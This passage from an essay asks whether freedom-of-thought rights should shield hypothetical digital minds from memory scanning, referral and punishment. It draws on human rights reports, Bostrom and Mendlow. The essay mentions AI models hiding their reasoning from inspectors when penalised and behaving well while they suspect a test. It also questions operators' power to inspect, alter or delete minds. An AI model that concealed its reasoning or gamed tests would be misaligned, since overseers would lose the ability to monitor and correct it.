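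The researcher would have a much better answer than Butt had. The guidance could affect him only if a university acted on it, whereas an order to scan every memory would affect every digital mind from the day it took effect. If companies carried out the scans secretly, the researcher could also cite the European Court's decisions on secret surveillance. Those decisions did not help Butt, partly because he faced no prosecution, but the researcher might face one under section 58. Its privacy claim would also be stronger than his, because it has published nothing.

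The challenge could therefore probably go ahead. But privacy is a qualified right, and the government might still win by showing that the scans were necessary and well supervised. The breadth of the scans would be hard to defend. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a government body monitoring AI chips could gain extensive access to information about companies and the population at large, although it is unclear how much this would add to existing digital surveillance. Human customers whose data passed through the same chips might also have claims.

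The researcher might be able to prove a chilling effect. Butt could not show which students had thought of inviting him and decided against it, but if the researcher started to think about the water supply and stopped because it expected a scan, its memory might contain the decision and the reason. To use this evidence, the researcher would have to show a court the thoughts it wanted to keep private.

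### Punishing an unexecuted intention

Shaheed's 2021 report would rule out punishment even if the researcher fully intended to attack the city. The company or the police could not defend a punishment by showing that they had read the memory accurately.

There are practical reasons to disregard claims of accuracy. Shaheed cited a study that identified suicidal thoughts from brain scans with up to 91% accuracy, but noted that such methods were far less accurate outside the laboratory. Yet an Indian court had accepted a form of neuroimaging as evidence that a murder defendant was lying about their memories, and imposed a life sentence. Reading a digital mind might be much more reliable, but an inspector could still mistake a hypothetical for a plan.

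The report leaves open what counts as punishment. Deleting the researcher because of its intention would surely count. But if officials only suspended it for a month, they could call the suspension protective, as Australia's High Court did with the detention law in Benbrika's case. A ban on punishing thought would then allow a good deal of harsh treatment.

Legal scholars have begun to look for ways to decide when mental privacy deserves absolute protection and when qualified protection is enough. A chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2025) suggests considering the mental effects of an interference and the method that causes them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. A scan that changed nothing in the researcher's memory might seem fairly mild in its effects and method. But the researcher depends on the company for its existence, and that vulnerability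 would strengthen its claim to protection.

In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that addresses mental privacy. According to Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026), the recommendation asks states to prevent unlawful surveillance, manipulation and coercive control, but creates no binding treaty obligations. It deals with brain-computer interfaces and neural data, so the researcher could rely on it only by analogy.

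### A duty on hosting companies to refer

Hosting companies do not have the Prevent duty. If the law were changed to give it to them, an employee who found the reasoning could refer the researcher to the police, much as a teacher refers a pupil. None of the precedents clearly forbids this. English courts have not decided whether Prevent interferes with the forum internum, and the government would say that a referral is not a punishment. A court would probably treat this as a privacy case. Under the ruling in II's case, the police could not keep a copy of the researcher's thoughts once they had no policing purpose for it.

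However, a teacher can report only what a pupil says or does, while the company would be reporting a thought. The Human Rights Committee's rule against compelled disclosure does not quite fit, because a company that copies thoughts without asking has not exactly compelled anyone to disclose them. But the researcher has even less choice than someone who is compelled. A duty to search memories would therefore be much harder to defend than a duty to report a plan that staff happened to see while repairing a fault.

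The law would also have to say what companies should look for. In her 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ní Aoláin argued that measures based entirely on an undefined concept can never be compatible with necessity and proportionality. She was writing about violent extremism, but a duty to refer "dangerous reasoning" would have the same fault. Anyone who protects a water supply has to think about how it could fail, so under such a duty a cautious company might refer every digital engineer it hosted.

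If a Channel panel then offered the researcher a mentor, the researcher could in theory refuse, but its consent would mean little if the company could suspend it for refusing. Shaheed's questions about consent and unequal power would count heavily against such an offer unless the law guaranteed that refusing had no adverse consequences.

### The argument for preventive monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for preventive monitoring in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it.

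One of his examples is an easy way to make a nuclear weapon from common materials. A few people would use it whatever the penalty, so deterrence would fail. Censorship would fail because someone else could rediscover the method, and governments could not restrict materials that were already everywhere. States would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction.

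Bostrom imagined a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers would check anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He thought that if an easily made nuclear weapon destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

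He did not claim that governments should build this system now. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection against such technologies would require. He also accepted that the same powers could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and did not say whether the benefits outweighed these dangers.

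Bostrom's argument does not straightforwardly justify reading the researcher's memory. Losing one city's water would be a disaster, but civilisation would survive it. The argument is stronger if thousands of copies of the researcher could reach the same conclusion and attack hundreds of cities at once. Even then, the tag Bostrom imagines monitors what people do and say, and he wants to stop people who have begun to prepare. To justify scanning memories, a supporter must also assume that a digital mind could go from a conclusion to an attack too quickly for anyone to intervene. If that is true, waiting for it to act could be reckless. But if the water company can block unauthorised commands, officials can protect the city without reading anyone's thoughts.

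Human rights law is a further obstacle because the Covenant protects thought absolutely, so a government could not justify an intrusion on the forum internum by the number of lives at stake. It would have to argue that scanning a memory is not such an intrusion, or that the treaty should change. O'Callaghan and Shiner (2025), in *Non-ideal Theory and Protecting Freedom of Thought*, ask whether the rights not to reveal thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them impermissibly altered should ever give way in circumstances of injustice.

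*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests a less intrusive kind of surveillance. It says that surveillance may prevent harm if many people have access to advanced AI, and that AI systems could do the monitoring and then have their memories wiped. Wiping their memories would remove much of the problem in II's case, because nobody would keep a file on a harmless researcher, but it would not satisfy a researcher who objected to the scan itself.

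The same technology could also be very useful to a repressive government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI surveillance and lie detection could help authoritarian governments find dissenters and tighten their control. The legal limits are uncertain even when the suspects are human. *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* (2026) finds that it is still not clear enough how human rights law governs the AI that states use to detect and predict terrorism.

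### The argument for protecting digital thought

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that constant monitoring can wrong a digital mind. They imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers watch her thoughts, usually without her knowledge. When she comes to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, they delete the belief. Bradley and Saad compare the monitoring to a totalitarian state's surveillance of its citizens' thoughts and call the deletion brainwashing. Emma's consent would not excuse the monitoring if her makers had shaped her mind until she was willing to give it.

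Bradley and Saad also consider whether the makers may destroy Emma because she could become dangerous. They liken this to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe if misused. The comparison fits the digital researcher well, because all anyone knows is that it could explain how to disable the water supply. Bradley and Saad add that a company can hardly plead self-defence when it knowingly created the danger. This is a strong reply to the company, but it is weaker against the city's residents, who did not create the researcher and would suffer if it attacked.

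Their argument would also count against the memory-wiping monitors if they were digital minds, since Emma's makers regularly erase her memory as a safeguard.

Bradley and Saad oppose releasing such minds unchecked and recommend that developers delay creating them until the ethical problems are resolved. Delay would avoid the conflict between safety and privacy, but it does little to help the company decide what to do with a researcher that already exists.

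Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a more political argument in *Artificial Persons*, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. In their view, an AI system could be a person without feeling anything, provided it had a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They do not think present systems have these capacities but believe developers may soon be able to build systems that do. They argue that a liberal state should judge these capacities from behaviour, and that examining a candidate's inner experience before recognising it as a person would be illiberal and insulting.

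The objection was to tests of sentience, not to police searches. Its principle is that a state should not inspect people's inner lives to decide what it owes them. This plausibly extends to the researcher, because the state would then also need a very good reason to inspect people's inner lives for plans. But liberal states already let police read a suspect's diary with a warrant, so the principle does not show that every search of a digital memory would be wrong.

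Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject simply giving artificial persons the same rights as humans. An artificial person might copy itself, merge with its copies or survive indefinitely, and they think political philosophy has to work out afresh what such a person could claim. Their case for personhood therefore does not establish that the researcher should have the full human right to freedom of thought. Some American legislators want to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance, and a dozen US states have considered bills to do so since 2022.

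Full protection would require the most sacrifice if nobody could tell whether the researcher was a person. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers AI systems that are 15% likely to be persons with rights and 85% likely to be ordinary artefacts. Treating them as full equals would mean respecting their privacy, leaving them free from interference, and rescuing two of them before one human in an emergency. A city that refused for this reason to let anyone read the researcher's memory would accept some danger to its residents to protect something that was probably not a person. If it allowed the search, it would take a 15% chance of violating a person's most private thoughts. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) treats the ethics of surveilling possibly conscious systems as an open question.

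## Where the comparison with digital minds fails

The case for extending freedom of thought to a digital mind depends on why punishing thought is wrong. Some of the usual reasons rest on facts about human beings that may not hold for a digital mind, such as the difficulty of knowing what another person is thinking.

In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow found all the prevailing justifications for not punishing thought inadequate. He wanted one that would show that punishment wrongs the thinker even when the thought is dangerous and wicked and can be proved. He compared the problem to torture. The unreliable information torture produces is a good reason to avoid it, but the victim's main complaint is about what the torturer did to him.

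Mendlow's article and the UN's account of the right are probably not independent authorities, and the article may have influenced the UN's account. Shaheed's 2021 list of thoughts a state may never punish (beliefs, desires, fantasies and unexecuted intentions) has the same four items in the same order as Mendlow's opening sentence. According to his curriculum vitae (2026), Mendlow also took part in a workshop on freedom of thought that the rapporteur convened in June 2021.

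### Whether anyone can know a thought

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that no earthly court can search the heart, and that a court cannot punish what it cannot know. Mendlow replied that courts already rely on intentions that defendants never carried out. A US carjacking law requires an intention to kill or seriously harm, and in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) the Supreme Court held that a willingness to do so if necessary is enough. Holloway had planned to steal cars without hurting anyone, but an accomplice testified that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". That testimony seems to have been the only proof of his intention.

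Mendlow accepted that intentions are hard to prove and that a law against them would tempt police to rely on confessions. These are good practical reasons not to punish thoughts, but they weaken as proof improves.

Evidence of what a digital mind thought might be much better than it is for a person, because the mind's operator could record every state it passes through, but someone would still have to interpret the record. Suppose the digital researcher's memory contains the sentence "close the valves at night, when nobody is watching". This may be a plan, an example of what an attacker would do, a line from a novel or an idea the researcher rejected a moment later.

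Courts have had to distinguish intent from fantasy even when they had the defendant's own words. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, exchanged detailed online messages about kidnapping and eating women. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but the trial judge and, in 2015, an appeals court found that the prosecution had not proved the messages were more than fantasy. On Mendlow's account, someone who intends to kill is committed to watching for an opportunity, taking it when practicable and avoiding anything that would make the killing impossible. An inspector examining a digital mind would need to find that pattern across many memories, since one alarming sentence would prove little.

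A full record of a digital mind's thoughts creates a different danger once that mind has done something minor, because a penalty for the act could also punish the thoughts behind it. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, Mendlow (2020) argued that the law should punish only the criminal action, never the accompanying state of mind as a separate wrong, though he noted that no recognised rule of criminal law requires this. He gave the example of someone who tries to kill by sticking pins in a doll. Since this harms nobody, a long sentence would punish the person's malice.

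Suppose the researcher hates the city and looks up the water company's opening hours as the first step in a plan. If the researcher were human, prosecutors would have the search and some guesses about the motive. With a digital mind, they would also have a complete account of the hatred, and a judge might easily base the sentence on it. Under Mendlow's rule, any punishment would have to be very light.

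### Whether a thought is harmless until someone acts on it

The law punishes reckless drivers and people who keep volatile explosives even before anyone gets hurt. Mendlow argued that a capable person who has firmly decided to kill may be at least as dangerous. People can abandon their intentions, but they tend to stick to their decisions. If he is right, harmlessness cannot explain why the law never punishes people for intentions alone, so a digital mind would not lose its protection merely because its intentions were dangerous.

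R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, offers a different explanation. He argues that the state should treat someone who intends a crime as a responsible person who may still change his mind. Officials may argue with him, but they should not punish him until he begins the crime. Mendlow objected that continuing to give someone the benefit of the doubt is naive, not respectful, when the evidence of a firm intention is unambiguous.

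Duff's argument does not transfer well to a mind that can act within moments of reaching a conclusion. A man who decides to attack a railway station has to travel there, and a friend may talk him out of it on the way. A fast digital mind might have as many chances to reconsider, but all within a second, which would leave nobody else time to persuade it. This is a good reason to put a delay or a human check between such a mind and dangerous equipment, but a weaker reason to punish the thought, because the mind has not acted on it, even if it could have done so quickly.

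A digital mind might also do harm just by thinking, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". A very capable one might predict people's behaviour by simulating them, and if the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated people might be conscious. The mind could then make them suffer, or delete them once it had its answer, without affecting anything outside itself.

A novelist who imagines a torture scene hurts nobody, which is one reason the law can leave imagination alone. If a digital mind, unlike a human one, could imagine a person in such detail that the imagined person suffered, the state would have much the same reason to intervene as when a parent harms a child at home. Judges would have to decide either that the absolute right to freedom of thought does not cover such thoughts or that simulating a person in detail is an act, even though it happens inside a mind. The second answer seems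 better, because a law could then forbid certain simulations whatever the mind believed or intended.

Enforcing such a law would be difficult. Officials might have to look inside minds to find the simulations, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a simulated person is conscious. Stopping the simulation might also kill the person it was meant to protect.

### Whether a mind is anyone else's to govern

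Mendlow's own explanation is that punishing thought is an indirect form of mind control. His first premise, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish a type of wrong only if it may in principle use force to stop that wrong simply because it is wrong. Police may, for example, take untaxed cigarettes from a street seller's hand or lead a bomb-maker out of his laboratory. His second premise is that the state may never forcibly alter a thought simply because it is wrong, since people have a right to mental integrity, meaning freedom from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. So the state may not punish thoughts either.

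He tested the second premise by imagining a device that detects malevolent intentions very reliably and removes them without other damage. He thought using it would still wrong the thinker. No such device exists for humans, but a company that hosts a digital mind might come close to having one, so the example has much more practical relevance for digital minds.

Mendlow did not claim to have fully justified either premise. He suspected that the right to mental integrity comes from personhood, because people's mental states determine who they are more than their actions do. If so, the argument protects only digital minds that are persons.

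The right to mental integrity might matter even more to a digital person than to a human one. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel have objected that this right is superfluous because more familiar rights already cover the same ground. Officials who force a drug on a prisoner, for example, violate his body as well as his mind. Aas answers the objection in *In defence of mental integrity*. The objection is less convincing for a digital mind, which may have no body to violate.

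Unlike the Covenant's protection of thought, Mendlow's right is not absolute. He accepted that police might use a stun grenade to disrupt a terrorist's intention before he detonates a bomb. He could even imagine a state detaining people for their thoughts alone if nothing less would protect the public, although he doubted that any state could prove this. By the same reasoning, officials could pause a digital mind that was about to attack, but could not delete its intention merely because the intention was wicked. The protection therefore depends heavily on the reason officials give, and they will often be able to cite a danger. They would also have to show that no less intrusive measure would work, which would be hard if they could disconnect the mind from the network.

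Kiel Brennan-Marquez disputed the first premise in a reply whose abstract CrimProf Blog published as *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019). He thought Mendlow had the connection backwards, because a power to control an activity implies a power to punish it, but not the reverse. He warned that Mendlow's principle would expand the state's power by letting it, in principle, directly control anything it may punish.

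In *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?* (2020), Mendlow answered that this did not affect his moral argument. He argued that if stopping something because it is wrong would violate a person's rights, then imposing terrible consequences on him for the same reason should violate them too. He also rejected the main counterexample, the offence of being under the influence of drugs. Brennan-Marquez had said that the state may punish this but never forcibly interrupt it.

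Brennan-Marquez's worry is more serious for digital minds. Police can stop a human hacker by taking away his keyboard, without interfering with his mind. A digital mind's actions and thoughts may be computations on the same server, so it could be hard to stop its actions without altering its thoughts.

Mendlow's argument also gives digital minds little protection against being read. He wrote that the government may question, follow and watch a person who intends a crime without invading his mental integrity. A scan that changes nothing in a digital mind's memory might be permissible for the same reason.

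Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, defended the ban on punishing thought without relying on a comparison with mind control. The paper argues that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, which partly consists of believing and intending whatever seems justified to them, even if it is false or odious. This argument would apply to any digital person that thinks in the same sense. Wallace-Wolf's dissertation (2020) also argued for a limit on learning the thoughts that a person keeps private in a diary. That limit would be valuable to a digital mind, which may have nowhere to keep a thought private except in a memory that its operator can open.

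### Whether policing thought drives it into hiding

People behave differently when they know someone is watching. Shaheed cited reports that Chinese university students in Australia, and academics in 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, censor themselves because they fear sanctions against themselves or their relatives. He noted that such pressure may limit what people express without coercively altering what they think, although it could affect how their thinking develops. The reports mostly concern what people stopped saying or publishing, so they are stronger evidence about expression than about thought.

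A student who stops criticising the government in public can go on criticising it in her head. A digital mind whose thoughts are constantly inspected has no such privacy, so its only safe course may be to stop thinking about the subject. An honest digital mind employed as an engineer might then avoid working out how a water supply could fail, which would leave the city less safe. A digital mind might instead learn to reason in a form that inspectors misread, since penalising an AI model for what appears in its visible reasoning can teach it to conceal that reasoning.

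This consideration therefore still applies fairly well to digital minds, but it is a stronger argument against punishment than against inspection. If the operator reads the record and punishes nothing in it, the mind has less reason to disguise its thoughts, provided it believes the operator will keep to this policy after finding something frightening.

### Whether copies would make prediction reliable

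Tools for assessing extremism risk have mostly lacked follow-up studies, which would be much easier to carry out on digital minds. An inspector could copy a mind a thousand times, place the copies in different simulated situations and count how many attack somebody. By repeating this with many minds, the inspector could find out how often a tool correctly predicts their behaviour.

Suppose this work produces a test with 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, and officials apply it to 100,000 digital minds, 10 of them dangerous. The test flags 9 of the dangerous minds and 0.01% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 10. Nearly half of the 19 flagged minds are dangerous, compared with about one in 1,100 flagged people in the earlier example of a human city, where the specificity was 90%. For nine in ten flagged minds to be dangerous, the specificity would have to reach about 99.999%.

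These averages can mislead if many of the minds are copies of one another. Identical minds in the same state will produce the same result on the same test, so any error in testing one will be repeated in the others.

Suppose the 99,990 harmless minds consist of ten groups of 9,999 identical copies, and the test has a 0.01% chance of misreading each group. The expected number of false alarms is still about 10. But in roughly 999 cases out of 1,000 there would be none, and in the remaining case there would usually be 9,999. If the 10 dangerous minds were also identical, the test would have a 90% chance of catching all of them and would otherwise catch none.

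Repeating the test on identical copies would not reveal the mistake, because their matching answers would add no independent evidence. Varying the situations would help, but only if they resembled those the mind will meet in use. A mind that suspected it was being tested might also behave well until the test ended, much as Ali Harbi Ali deceived Prevent officials. The original would go on having new experiences after the test, so the result would gradually become out of date.

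The method also raises a moral problem. If the original is a person, the copies presumably are too, so the inspector would be deceiving a thousand persons, and perhaps then deleting them, to learn about one. This is close to what Bostrom calls mind crime.

Better accuracy would strengthen the case for preventive steps such as keeping a flagged mind away from a city's control systems. But Mendlow and Shaheed both object to punishing thought even when officials have identified the thought correctly, so better accuracy would not answer their objection. Even if every copy attacked the city in a simulation, the original would have attacked nobody. Punishing the original would mean punishing one person for what others did, or for what it would probably have done itself.

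### Who is bound when the monitor is a company

The company that runs a digital mind would probably be the first to read its thoughts. Mendlow's first premise concerns the state's power to punish, so it does not directly restrict a company. The right to mental integrity he describes applies more widely, since his examples include both a totalitarian government that brainwashes its citizens and a cult leader who brainwashes followers.

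Because the human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, Shaheed could only make recommendations to them. He relied on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. He recommended that technology companies consider whether their products might violate freedom of thought, including when other people use them, and adopt alternatives that comply better with human rights law. He also recommended that they regularly publish reports on the problems they find.

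His advice on brain data shows how poorly rules designed for humans can fit a digital mind. He says companies should obtain informed consent, let people delete their stored data at any time and, where possible, process raw data on the device instead of uploading it to company servers. But a digital mind's brain is, in effect, the company's server. If the mind withdrew consent and asked the company to delete its data, it might be asking the company to erase its memory or end its life.

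Shaheed also reported a concern that employers who monitor workers' brain activity might punish them for thinking about forming a union. A human worker can at least resign, but a digital mind could leave only if another company agreed to host it and its current host agreed to let it go. That host might therefore have more power over it than most governments have over their citizens.

A digital mind with rights would have the clearest case if the state had ordered the scan, because it could then challenge the order. If a company scanned the mind on its own initiative and gave the police the results, the police would have to justify keeping and using those results. The Human Rights Act also applies to private bodies when they carry out public functions, so it might cover a company that ran a monitoring programme for the government.

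The hardest case is a company that hosts digital minds, scans them for its own purposes and deletes those it distrusts. The digital mind, or someone acting for it, would have to argue that the state had failed in its duty to protect it from private interference. The European Court's rulings on employers would help, but a court might allow a host more freedom than an employer, because the host could say that it was only inspecting its own computers. A statute could settle this by limiting when a host may read, alter or delete a mind, and by requiring the host to justify its decision to someone outside the company.
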